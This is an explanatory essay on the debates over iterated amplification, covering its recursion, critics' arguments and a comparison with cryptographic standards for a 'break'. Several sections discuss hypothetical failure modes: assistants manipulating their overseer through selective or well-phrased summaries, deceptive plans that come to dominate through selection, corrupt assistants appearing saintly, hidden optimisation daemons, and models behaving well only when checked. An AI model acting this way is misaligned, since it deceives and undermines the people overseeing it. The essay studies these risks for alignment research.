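# The public disputes over iterated amplification, and why they did not settle whether it was broken

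## What iterated amplification is and who argued about it

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems that are more capable than people but remain aligned with their users. A person works through hard questions with the help of many copies of a weak AI assistant. The results become training data for a stronger assistant, and the person starts again with copies of that one. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked on the idea at OpenAI, developed it in a series of blog posts from the mid-2010s. Several critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, argued in public that it could not work, or that nobody had yet described a version that would. Christiano and others replied. The exchanges were most frequent in the spring of 2018, and they ended without agreement on whether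 the critics had shown that the method fails.

### The problem it addresses

Training a machine learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. In Go, a program can check who won. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or score it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks for which neither kind of signal is available, such as setting economic policy, advancing a science or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine does them. Developers could judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. They usually rely instead on a short-term measure that correlates with what they want. The paper gives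 the example of user-reported satisfaction, where a system that optimises hard for the measure may learn to fake good results or manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, described a trade-off between safety and capability. A system that only imitates a human expert is less risky because its behaviour stays within a known range, but this also limits its capability. A system that learns from a reward for the eventual consequences of its actions can find strategies no person would have thought of, but the reward will be a proxy for what people care about, and the best way to satisfy a proxy may be disastrous. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get far past human ability using only lower-risk training steps.

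### The recursion

Write H for the person and A[n] for the assistant after n rounds. The scheme is then one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Amplify(H, A[n]) is a composite system in which H answers a question with the help of many copies of A[n]. It is slow and expensive to run, so Distill trains a single fast model to reproduce what the composite does. H stays the same throughout while the assistants change.

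Suppose H is choosing between two flats. The first assistant, A[0], can handle only questions that H could answer at a glance, such as what rent is stated on a given page of the lease. In round one, H takes a slightly harder question, "What would the first flat cost me each month?" H asks four copies of A[0] one subquestion each, about the rent, the service charge, the last tenant's electricity bill, and the price of a bus pass, then adds up the answers. Together, H and the copies have answered a question that A[0] could not answer alone. After many such sessions on different questions, a training run produces A[1], which takes the question and the paperwork and gives the monthly cost directly.

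In round two, H turns to the underlying question, "Which flat should I rent?", and asks copies of A[1] what each flat would cost per month, how many hours of travel a week each would involve, and whether either lease contains a clause H would regret. One round earlier, each of these questions would have taken H a whole session. H weighs the answers and might decide that an extra half hour of sleep is worth forty pounds a month. That judgement also goes into the training data, so A[2] should learn something about how H trades money against time, as well as some facts about leases.

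The number of people the model imitates grows quickly. A commenter on Cotra's post calculated that, with two copies per round and an A[0] that gives no help, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. With k copies, the recurrence is N[n+1] = 1 + k·N[n], starting from N[0] = 0, so N[n] = (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1). Ten copies and six rounds give 111,111 people, each making one small contribution.

Cotra compared the procedure to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, and a tree search uses the network many times to find better moves than the network would alone. This search is the amplification step. In the distillation step, the network is trained to predict the search's choices, and the search then starts again from the improved network. The analogy does not extend to the objective, because AlphaGo Zero's search has an external one, winning under the rules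 of Go. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues stress, the objective is only implicit in the way H splits up questions and recombines the answers.

Some details of the scheme matter for the disputes and are easy to get wrong. In Cotra's example, A[0] performs at nearly human level from the start. A commenter called this misleading, based on Christiano's remarks in another thread. In the 2018 paper, the assistant starts by answering at random. H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone, the assistant learns to copy those answers, and from then on H can do slightly better with its help than without it. The assistant trains continuously, rather than in separate rounds, on a target that keeps moving slightly ahead of it.

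Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to find its own way of solving a task, possibly by treating the problem as a whole, so it need not contain the tree of subquestions. They thought this flexibility was important because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. Since the model can use its own method, nobody can learn how it reaches its answers by reading the transcripts of H's sessions. In distillation, the new model can be trained to imitate the composite, or the composite can score the new model's answers and training can push it towards high scores. Christiano and colleagues guessed that many important applications would need the second form.

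### Four terms

Christiano named the limit of the imitative version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and credited the recursive acronym to Yudkowsky. In January 2016 he described it as a person who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they had the machine to consult. This expands into an infinite tree of people, each passing subquestions down and answers back up. In symbols, HCH = Amplify(H, HCH). Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach this fixed point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful in argument because it removes every imperfection of training. If HCH itself would give foolish or dangerous answers, imitating it more accurately would not fix them.

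Christiano uses *aligned* to describe an AI's motive. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned but mistaken if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also overlook side effects, make moral errors, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition was extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. Other participants used the word more broadly, to cover whether the AI's actions turn out to be good for people.

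In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses *corrigible* to describe an agent that helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control. He credits Yudkowsky with the concept, but Yudkowsky used the word for a different property.

A *competitive* system is nearly as capable and as cheap as the unaligned system it would replace. Christiano (2017) explains in a set of slides, *Scalable AI control*, that he insists on this because developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment if no such system exists. Hubinger later divided the requirement into training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want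 advanced AI for. Cotra thought the running costs would probably be acceptable, since the end product is just another learned model, but left the cost of training open. Many objections to the scheme can be answered by making it slower or weaker, but the requirement limits how many such answers Christiano could accept.

### The inductive claim

The argument for the scheme is structured like a proof by induction, though Christiano never claimed to have a proof. It starts with a weak, aligned assistant, A[0]. The inductive step assumes that A[n] is aligned and adds two conditions. First, H working with copies of A[n] must form a composite system that is still aligned and more capable than A[n] by some margin g. Second, distilling that system into a new model, A[n+1], must preserve alignment and lose less than g in capability. If both conditions hold at every step, each assistant is aligned and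 more capable than the one before.

If we grant the starting point, iterated amplification depends on two premises, and the public disputes were about these. The *amplification premise* is that a person and many aligned assistants together form an aligned system that can do more than any one of the assistants. The *distillation premise* is that a fast model trained on that system keeps its alignment and most of its ability.

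Cotra's further condition was that at least some human experts must be able to keep using assistants to reach arbitrarily high capability, given enough memory and time. She included it because capability can rise at every step and still level off. She said her conditions seemed necessary but were "likely not sufficient". In practice, the critics treated this condition as part of the amplification premise when they asked whether hard thinking can be broken into small pieces at all.

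The property that the induction should preserve is also not quite settled. Christiano's early posts described the agents as "benign", but in *Corrigibility* he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along. An induction over many rounds needs a property that does not weaken a little each time, and he believed a corrigible system would tend to repair small drifts in its own values.

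### The participants

Christiano had the most at stake, since iterated amplification was his main line of research. Filan (2021), introducing him for a podcast interview, says that he completed a doctorate in learning theory, worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then joined the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. METR's *Paul Christiano*, a short biography from an AI evaluation organisation he once advised, adds that he led the research on training AI systems from human preferences. That method depends on people being able to judge what the system does, and iterated amplification is meant for cases where they cannot.

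Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical foundations of reasoning and agency because it believed safe AI would require them. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered a cash prize for the best evidence against his own approach. He wrote that one way it might fail was that amplification would not get around the problems MIRI cared about after all, and would need a much deeper understanding of cognition. A working version of the scheme would have considerably weakened the case for MIRI's programme. Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI by the time she assessed Christiano's agenda, was sympathetic to many of his intuitions but doubted that the theory could go much further.

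Dai, a programmer and cryptographer known for an early proposal for digital money, had argued with Christiano for years about whether it is enough for an AI to respect its users' intentions when those users have not solved the philosophical problems that determine what a good future is. Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on how to extract human preferences and on confined question-answering AIs. His main worry about Christiano's scheme was also about preferences, and he said he had no real objection to the distillation step.

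Not everyone took a side. William Saunders explained the scheme rather than attacking it, though one of his explanations set out a design constraint that Christiano said would make people less optimistic. Rohin Shah, who started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, commented on Christiano's posts and later debated Yudkowsky directly. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence, and according to Cotra, it was working on two of her conditions: that amplification preserves alignment, and that people can keep using it to reach higher capability.

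### When and where

From about 2014, Christiano argued with Dai and with researchers at MIRI in blog posts and comment threads, many of them on the discussion forum LessWrong. He published his post on HCH in January 2016. Armstrong criticised ALBA, the predecessor of iterated amplification, in a post titled *ALBA* on LessWrong and the Intelligent Agents Forum, a smaller site for technical work. Christiano published his account of corrigibility on 10 June 2017. He and Dai both joined a long discussion in the comments on Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017).

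The exchange was concentrated between March and July 2018. Yudkowsky wrote up his objections on 16 March, and MIRI later put them on its website with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Armstrong (2018) had published his main critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, by 30 March. Dai posted a question on 1 April about whether corrigibility can be learned safely. Christiano published his definition of alignment on 7 April, and Armstrong published a second piece, on the limits of corrigibility, on 10 April. The prize contest closed on 20 April. An FAQ on Christiano's agenda appeared on LessWrong on 1 July, and Armstrong returned to the inductive argument on 10 September.

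In October 2018, OpenAI released the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, which reported experiments on toy algorithmic tasks. Christiano and Amodei announced iterated amplification on the company's website and described the exploration so far as preliminary. That November, the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, began republishing Christiano's posts as a sequence, which drew new comments. Ought, meanwhile, pursued its own tests with human participants.

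Yudkowsky returned to the wider disagreement in late 2021, in a series of conversations with Christiano and others that MIRI organised and published. Filan's interview with Christiano dates from December of that year, and the conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky appeared on 28 February 2022. Doubts remained in March 2026, when a new post on LessWrong addressed "IDA skeptics" in its title.

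## What counts as a break in cryptography

Whether the critics of iterated amplification showed that it fails depends on the standard of proof. Cryptographers call a scheme broken when someone has demonstrated, in a way others can check, that this exact scheme fails a stated goal against a stated adversary. Dai had worked as a cryptographer and Christiano compared his own project with cryptography, so two of the main participants in the disputes knew this standard.

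### The security game

A simple case is a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. If Alice and Bob share a 128-bit secret, both can run G on it and use the long output to scramble a message bit by bit. An eavesdropper who cannot tell that output from truly random bits learns nothing useful from the scrambled message.

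The output cannot really be random. As Rosulek (2018), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, points out, a seed of λ bits has only 2^λ possible values, so a generator that doubles the length of its seed can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) strings of the doubled length. What matters is whether anyone can notice this in a reasonable time. Wu, in *Attacks and Reductions in Cryptography*, a set of course notes, makes this precise with a game between a challenger and an adversary. The game comes in two versions. In one, the challenger picks a random seed s and hands the adversary the string t = G(s). In the other, t is a random string of the same length. The adversary, which knows how G works but does not know the seed, looks at t and outputs a single bit. Its score is its advantage:

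Advantage = |Pr[adversary outputs 1 on generator output] − Pr[adversary outputs 1 on random bits]|

An adversary that always outputs 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin also has an advantage of 0. An adversary that is never wrong has an advantage of 1. The generator is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, and "negligible" means the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ.

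Without the limit on running time, no generator would be secure, because an adversary could try every seed and output 1 if any of them produced t.

### A weak generator and its advantage

Rosulek's example of a bad generator outputs its seed twice, so the 4-bit seed 1101 becomes 11011101. The adversary outputs 1 if the two halves of a string match. The halves of the generator's output always match, so the adversary outputs 1 with probability 1. Of the 256 possible 8-bit strings, 16 have matching halves, so on a random string the adversary outputs 1 with probability 1/16. The advantage is the difference between these probabilities, 15/16.

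With a seed this short, an adversary could do at least as well against any generator by listing all 16 outputs. Repeating the seed is a bad design because the attack stays easy to run as the seed grows. For a 128-bit seed, listing the outputs would take 2¹²⁸ runs of the generator, while comparing the two halves of the output still takes one step and has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸.

Much smaller advantages also count. In *Stream ciphers*, Boneh gives the example of RC4, a cipher that many websites once relied on. The second byte of its output is zero with probability 2/256, compared with 1/256 for a random byte. An adversary that outputs 1 when that byte is zero has an advantage of only 1/256. But across 10,000 streams with fresh keys, that byte would be zero about 78 times on average for RC4 and about 39 times for random bytes, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

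### Practical attacks, theoretical attacks and faulty proofs

Some attacks require only equipment that anyone can buy. DVD encryption used a 40-bit key, and by 1999 an attacker could recover it in about 18 seconds on a 450-megahertz processor.

Academic cryptographers use the word "break" more widely. Schneier (2000), in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, applies it to any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force, which means trying every key. If brute force takes 2¹²⁸ encryptions, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ is a break, even if it also needs an unrealistic amount of data or storage. He calls such a result a "certificational weakness", evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised. The attack in this example is 262,144 times faster than brute force but still impractical, because a machine that did a trillion encryptions a second would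 need about 41 trillion years to finish it.

Cryptographers can still accept such an attack as a break because the designers claimed that no attack takes fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps, and that claim is false. Readers can check this by following the attack and counting its steps, without running it. An attack that reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2¹⁸ also suggests that the designers misunderstood something about their cipher, and the next attack may reduce it further. Schneier reports that most breaks start out against weakened versions of a cipher, such as 8 of the 16 rounds of the older DES cipher, and that people eventually extend them to the whole cipher, sometimes years later.

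A flaw in a security proof is weaker evidence of a break. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure, and Rosulek explains that such a proof would resolve P versus NP. Security proofs are therefore conditional. They show, usually by a reduction, that if one scheme is secure, so is another scheme built from it. Suppose G is secure, and a second generator, G′, flips every bit of G's output. To prove that G′ is secure, Wu assumes that some adversary A beats G′ and uses it to build an adversary B that beats G. B flips every bit of the string it receives, runs A on the result, and outputs A's answer. If the string came from G, A receives what G′ would have produced, and if the string was random, its flipped version is random too. B therefore has the same advantage against G as A has against G′, which contradicts the assumption that G is secure.

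If the proof omitted the flip, B would pass its string to A unchanged. A would then receive output from G, but the assumption about A covers only output from G′ and random strings. The proof would fail, yet G′ would be as secure as before. Another generator outputs G(s) followed by the seed s. A careless proof of its security might have B attach random bits where the seed should go, and it would fail for the same reason. But this generator is insecure, because an adversary can take the seed from the last λ bits, run G on it and compare the result with the rest. Wu calculates the advantage as 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of G's output. The same kind of mistake can therefore occur in a proof about a secure scheme or an insecure one. A gap in the inductive argument for iterated amplification would likewise remove a reason to believe in the scheme without showing that it fails.

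### Dai's attack, and his doubts about philosophy

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai (2025) tells a story from his internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom generator and planned to put it in a product. The standard advice is to use an established algorithm that has survived years of attempts to break it, because an amateur's design is very likely to be insecure. The inventor had rejected this advice, so Dai's boss thought the department would have to produce a practical attack, a way to predict the generator's future output from its past output without the seed. None of the department's three full-time cryptographers specialised in this kind of code-breaking, and an intern's time was cheaper, so Dai got the job, though he had no experience in the area either. He quickly found what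 he calls a clean attack, and the inventor switched to an established algorithm.

An adversary that can predict a generator's output can win the security game. Boneh calls a generator predictable if an efficient algorithm, given the bits so far, can guess the next one with probability greater than 1/2 + ε, where ε is not negligible. An adversary can run this algorithm and output 1 whenever the guess is correct. It then outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 + ε on generator output and exactly 1/2 on random bits, so its advantage is greater than ε.

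Dai contrasts the story with what he calls applied philosophy, which for him includes AI alignment and where clean attacks are rarely possible. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a counterintuitive implication or conflicts with other popular ideas, and anyone sufficiently committed to the idea can accept the implication and carry on. Philosophy also has no equivalent of the established algorithm to fall back on. Dai says he has almost always failed to talk people out of philosophical positions, and that this is one reason he is pessimistic about AI. He advises against building anything highly consequential on one's own theory of metaethics, the study of what values and morality are.

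Several commenters objected to the comparison. One thought it was good advice for software engineers but bad advice for researchers, who would stop inventing algorithms if they believed it, and said that LessWrong was more like the researchers. Dai pointed to a footnote that already encouraged people to think up new ideas in both fields, provided they did not deploy them too soon. Another commenter asked which feature of cryptography was meant to apply to metaethics, since cryptographers can recommend libraries that nobody has broken, but every metaethical theory has known problems. Dai answered that he meant people's tendency to be overconfident. That comparison is narrower than the story suggests. It supports caution about new ideas but, as another commenter complained, gives no guidance to someone who has to decide now. This commenter added that many people's existing moral views are whatever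 they were taught as children.

A commenter who had done some cryptography compared ethical theories to codes under adversarial pressure. It is easy to devise a code that works as long as nobody attacks it, and ethical theories mostly agree about everyday cases but disagree about unfamiliar, high-stakes ones, such as how to treat computer minds. Someone else argued that disagreement alone is no reason to be unsure, because we can ask where the rival intuitions came from and discount those with a suspect origin. This may be good advice, but people can dispute an intuition's origin as easily as the intuition itself.

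One commenter replied that Dai had been too kind to philosophy, because most philosophers would not recognise a clean attack. The commenter had once read an essay in class against the existence of abstract ideas, on the grounds that people who try to imagine the concept of a dog only imagine a particular dog. The commenter told the professor that this argument failed for the idea of an abstract idea. If people trying to imagine it imagine a particular abstract idea, then at least one exists, and if they don't, the essay's account is wrong. The professor shrugged. The commenter blamed the discipline, but a defender of the essay could have said that the example was an ordinary general idea mislabelled as abstract. The attack was therefore less clean than the commenter thought, which is close to Dai's original point.

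Dai relies mostly on his own experience and gives no list of failed attempts. His claim also fits some parts of an alignment proposal better than others. People can test whether a model trained in a certain way reproduces what its trainers showed it. The kind of question he had in mind is much closer to whether what the model reproduces is good enough to trust with the future.

### Five conditions for a break

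The intern's attack ended the argument because both sides already agreed on what would count as a break. The specification was fixed, the goal and the adversary were stated, both sides could check the evidence, and they agreed on who had to show what.

The inventor had submitted a complete generator, so he could not answer the attack by saying that he had meant a slightly different one. Small differences matter because flipping the output bits of a secure generator leaves it secure, while attaching the seed to the output makes it insecure. A designer can repair a broken scheme, but the repaired version is a new scheme and the original is still broken. Iterated amplification is less precisely specified, so an objection to a version that distills by imitation may not apply to one that distills by scoring.

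Without a stated goal, nobody can say whether a result is a failure. The one-time pad scrambles a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. If the key is never used again, the pad perfectly hides the message from someone who sees only the scrambled text. Anyone who has both the message and the scrambled text can work out the key, but this is not a failure if the goal was only to hide the message from someone who doesn't have it. In the alignment debate, a catastrophe that an AI causes by mistake refutes a claim that its actions will turn out well, but not a claim that it is aligned in Christiano's sense.

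The stated adversary defines what an attacker may see, what it may do and what resources it has. *Computer Security/Lecture Notes*, a set of university course notes, distinguishes attackers who have only encrypted text from those who also have matching pairs of original and encrypted text. A cipher may resist the first kind of attacker and fail against the second. For iterated amplification, the adversary could be a person who feeds the system corrupting inputs, which is the threat that security amplification is meant to reduce. It could also be the newly trained model, if it behaves well only when its inputs suggest that someone will check.

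A witness is evidence that a sceptic can test without trusting the person who found it. For the repeated seed, the witness is the instruction to compare the two halves. For an alignment scheme, it might be a particular question and the system's answer. Both sides would also have to agree that the answer is bad, and Dai expects trouble there because a determined defender can accept the answer.

In cryptography, anyone who calls a scheme broken has to produce an attack, and anyone who wants to deploy a scheme has to let other people attack it first. Dai's footnote sets the standard for deployment at extensive review and a consensus that the scheme is likely to be secure. Many schemes are neither broken nor fit to use. By custom, the inventor in Dai's story should have carried the burden of proof, but the research department ended up having to produce an attack. Dai guesses that this happened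 because the inventor had political clout or unusual confidence. Two people could agree on every fact about iterated amplification and still disagree about whether it has been refuted, if one is waiting for an attack and the other for a reason to trust it.

### Where cryptography falls short

Cryptographers do not always meet these conditions themselves. Schneier's textbook, *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, calls an algorithm computationally secure if nobody can break it with available resources, but concedes that "available" is open to interpretation. The word "break" is also less settled than his 2¹¹⁰ example suggests. According to the textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions*, the best known attacks on AES, today's standard cipher, are only slightly faster than brute force and far from feasible. AES is broken by Schneier's academic rule, but the chapter says it has no known severe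 vulnerability, and people sensibly go on using it.

The formal definition does not settle such cases, because it describes how an adversary's advantage changes as the seed or key grows without limit. A real cipher has a key of 128 or 256 bits, and someone has to judge separately whether that is long enough.

A game can also leave out something that matters. In the standard game for encryption, the adversary submits two messages of equal length and tries to tell which one the challenger encrypted, so anything an attacker could learn from a message's length does not count as a break. But if a program compresses a message before encrypting it, the length depends on the content, and the CRIME and BREACH attacks exploited systems that did this. The encryption could be secure by the definition while the system as a whole leaked secrets. Rosulek similarly warns that a pseudorandom generator's guarantee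 holds only if the seed is random, secret and not used for anything else.

Schneier warns that some published attacks contain mistakes, and he tells students that they cannot really understand an attack until they have implemented it. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps, so other cryptographers have to check the reasoning on paper and try the method on a smaller version of the cipher.

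## Whether a system built from aligned parts is itself aligned

The amplification premise is that a person and many aligned assistants together form an aligned system. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, began by pointing out that the assistants being aligned is not enough to show this. He expected Christiano to agree, and wanted to know what further assumption would be enough.

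### The bureaucracy argument

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the composite system would look like before distillation compressed it into a single model. Yudkowsky recalled him describing a crowd of people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

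The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that the room does not understand Chinese, since the man does not. Yudkowsky rejects that inference. He thinks a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands, and this worries him. Suppose someone passes in a menu. The room may order duck when the man would have preferred noodles. He can read neither the menu nor the order, so his tastes have no effect on what the room does.

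The argument about the bureaucracy is that an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands, and that nobody in a large bureaucracy of short-lived agents understands which actions of the whole have which consequences, or why. The whole may therefore do things that every member would have rejected. Yudkowsky's counterexample is moral people operating the parts of a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing one symbol at a time. Even if they are free to write a different symbol when their conscience objects, they cannot tell when to do so, because they do not understand the thoughts the machine is carrying out.

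The members could, however, refuse to run any computation they cannot follow. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought this would make the system safe but useless. The commenter called the members "human transistors" and compared them to ants in a very complicated colony. In the commenter's view, people who each contribute one small step could match a year of good scientific reasoning only by running an intelligence that none of them understood. Well-meaning people would either recognise the danger and stop, or carry on and risk a catastrophe. This dilemma holds only if hard reasoning always requires such an intelligence, which Christiano denied.

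Ordinary organisations are some evidence against the second premise. Another commenter observed that companies do things no employee could do alone and are usually only moderately misaligned. The commenter attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole, although they depend on middle managers for the detail. Yudkowsky could accept this, because he was worried about an organisation in which nobody understands the whole. He also granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". As he understood the scheme, the one-day limit existed because trainers could not collect enough training examples if each person had to work for a month.

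Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives reason to doubt the executive's view as well. He compares H at a late stage to a king with all-seeing ministers. H cannot take in the problem directly and relies on the assistants to summarise the facts and predict what each policy would do. The assistants can push H towards almost any decision by their choice of phrasing, while saying only true things. They need not conspire, because a shared bias would have the same effect. If Armstrong is right, giving one person a view of the whole helps only as far as the summaries are fair, and he thought nobody knew how to define a fair summary.

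### A Go player with no outside score

Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo stays aimed at winning through every round of search and training because a formal rule determines who has won.

He then described a system without such a rule. A recurrent neural network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can run for any number of steps. In his example, the network plays Go, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone amplifying it naively trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then starts the original network from that state, runs it for another 200 steps, trains again on the result, and so on. Because the original network was trying to win, this person expects every later version to keep trying to win.

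Yudkowsky stipulated that this network does not get arbitrarily better with more steps. Nothing in the procedure would reveal that it had stopped improving, because the network's only guide is its own opinions, whether they converge or diverge. He thought capability amplification had the same problem. It keeps the values of the system it amplifies because it uses no outside objective, which also means it has none to correct it.

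The example mixes two kinds of failure. A network may level off at mediocre moves, a risk Cotra had already listed as a separate condition. It may also drift from its goal and come to rate losing moves highly, which is closer to misalignment. In Go, anyone can detect either problem by playing some games. The scheme is meant for questions with no such test, so drift could go unnoticed for a long time.

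Christiano accepted most of this, including that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people, even those with little time, eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. This is an empirical claim about human reasoning, and neither man offered evidence for his side in the exchange.

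### The reply about optimisation

In reply to the bureaucracy argument, Christiano said he had never claimed that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He wrote that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" but results from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. Another commenter wrote that the alignment of the subagents ensures only that none of them is trying to sabotage the system, and that the rest has to come from careful thought beforehand about how they should act.

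Christiano also agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that if they do, the scheme is "back to square one". Yudkowsky gave the example of a bureaucracy so large that it implements a clever search for whatever wins its members' approval. He expected the search to find ways of manipulating them, since people who live for one day are not secure systems.

Armstrong had described how an innocent habit could create such a pressure. H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, gives each a different starting point, and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's acceptance fastest. Armstrong guessed that by A[n+4] the assistants would be extremely good at manipulating H, who would have only corrupted tools for fixing the problem.

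Some invented figures make his guess plausible. Suppose that 2 per cent of plans are misleading, that H accepts 90 per cent of misleading plans and 30 per cent of honest ones, and that each new assistant reproduces the mix of plans that H accepted. The odds that a plan is misleading then triple every round, rising from 2:98 to 162:98 after four rounds. By then about 62 per cent of plans are misleading, although nobody intended to deceive H and H never changed the rule for accepting plans. If H instead took one plan from one assistant and judged it on its merits, this pressure would be much weaker, but H would lose the benefit of choosing among many plans.

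H can make matters worse by rejecting assistants that seem corrupt. This favours assistants that seem uncorrupted, and Armstrong suspected that a corrupt assistant might find it easier to look saintly than an honest one would. A well-meaning H who distrusts the people at later stages could also cause trouble by using the assistants to steer them. Distillation would then turn this behaviour into a model that is good at manipulation. Armstrong thought that both of his examples "could be easily patched", but he objected that patching a method until nobody can find more holes is a disastrous way to make it safe. He wanted a principled reason to think that further holes were unlikely.

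### Who would detect it

Christiano's reply depends on the phrase "problematic optimisation", which he did not define in the exchange. He listed the need to better understand which forms of optimisation cause trouble as one of the open difficulties of his approach. Without a criterion, nobody can tell whether a proposed composite meets his condition. Still, the reply identifies something more specific for a defender of amplification to show than that the whole is good because its parts are.

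In the comments he described two ways the system might go wrong. People sometimes solve a problem by a flash of insight. A bureaucracy that cannot do this may have to search through many candidate solutions, and it might find one that works by fooling whoever evaluates it. People may also adopt a hypothesis because it predicts well, without being able to say why. Such a hypothesis could contain what the participants called an optimisation daemon, a process that pursues its own aims.

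He answered that members can divide up the work of checking like any other work. A daemon has to think about how to subvert the system, and the bureaucracy can find those thoughts by examining the hypothesis, if understanding them breaks down into small questions. The checkers will also need to search, but only in the easier ways that the daemon itself uses to make sense of the world, so the checking should not go on for ever. The process that evaluates a candidate solution can also be much larger than the search that found it.

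If this is right, the bureaucracy only needs to understand whether anything inside it is working against it, not everything it does. Yudkowsky's second premise would then be true but would not undermine Christiano's proposal. But people who cannot follow a calculation may also be unable to spot an adversary hidden in it, and Christiano argued for his view without working through an example. Yudkowsky later added that anyone who could inspect single steps of thought for properties that add up to an aligned intelligence would already know enough to build one directly. That seems too strong, because a referee can find the bad step in a proof without being able to write a correct proof. The difficulty for Christiano is that some computations may be bad only as a whole, with no single bad step to find.

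One commenter thought the whole approach was "just passing the alignment buck". The commenter argued that if members of the tree only have to do their jobs faithfully, their own values hardly matter, and everything depends on whether the procedure for combining their work is good. The commenter expected getting that procedure right to be as hard as the ordinary alignment problem. Christiano mostly addressed other points in his reply, but he conceded that his method only reduces finding a good solution to securely evaluating whether a solution is good. He regarded this as progress because he expected evaluation to be easier.

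### The charge of evasion

The angriest response came from a commenter who had read Shah's summary of the exchange, which condensed Christiano's reply to the statement that "there is no optimization pressure to be unaligned". The commenter wrote that there is obviously such pressure, since even normal humans have principal-agent problems, in which people who act for someone else pursue their own interests. The commenter added that denying this after years of argument was wilful blindness, and that they did not trust Christiano not to destroy the world.

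Christiano asked where he had made that claim. He had described removing the pressure as a goal, introducing his plan in the passage Shah summarised with the words "My goal is to". He also rejected the comparison with ordinary employees, because evolution has given people plenty of reasons to pursue their own ends. He named three sources of pressure he was struggling with. People in the system may deliberately use optimisation to stay competitive and be unable to align it. Ideas that are good at spreading may take over as messages pass from person to person. A person may sometimes, at random or in an unusual situation, start to scheme towards a harmful end.

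The commenter was not persuaded and called Christiano's writing on these problems hand-waving. The commenter thought the core fault was an assumption that engineers can make the system's environment non-adversarial. Christiano pointed to several of his posts, including one on security amplification, and the commenter dismissed one of them as only tangentially related. A bystander suspected that the commenter had misunderstood something technical but found the tone too combative to work out what.

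The text supports Christiano's account of what he had claimed. But the commenter was right that stating a goal is no reason to think it achievable, and Christiano himself had said it would be defensible to find no real grounds for optimism in his writings. The commenter admitted to not having treated the matter technically either. Neither described a particular composite system in which one of the three pressures prevails or is overcome.

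### Whether "preserve alignment" means anything

Armstrong had a different objection, which would apply even if everyone in the bureaucracy understood everything. He argued that alignment is nearly always conditional. A spam filter is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. A program that moves boxes may be aligned only as long as it cannot look more than 16 moves ahead. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the set of policies it can choose among. Armstrong thought that developers could probably achieve this:

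Whenever A[n] is aligned on its own tasks and with its own options, its successor is aligned on the same tasks with the same options.

But A[n+1] will face the tasks T[n+1] and have the options P[n+1]. For the induction to work, A[n+1] must be aligned on those tasks and with those options, which does not follow from the statement above.

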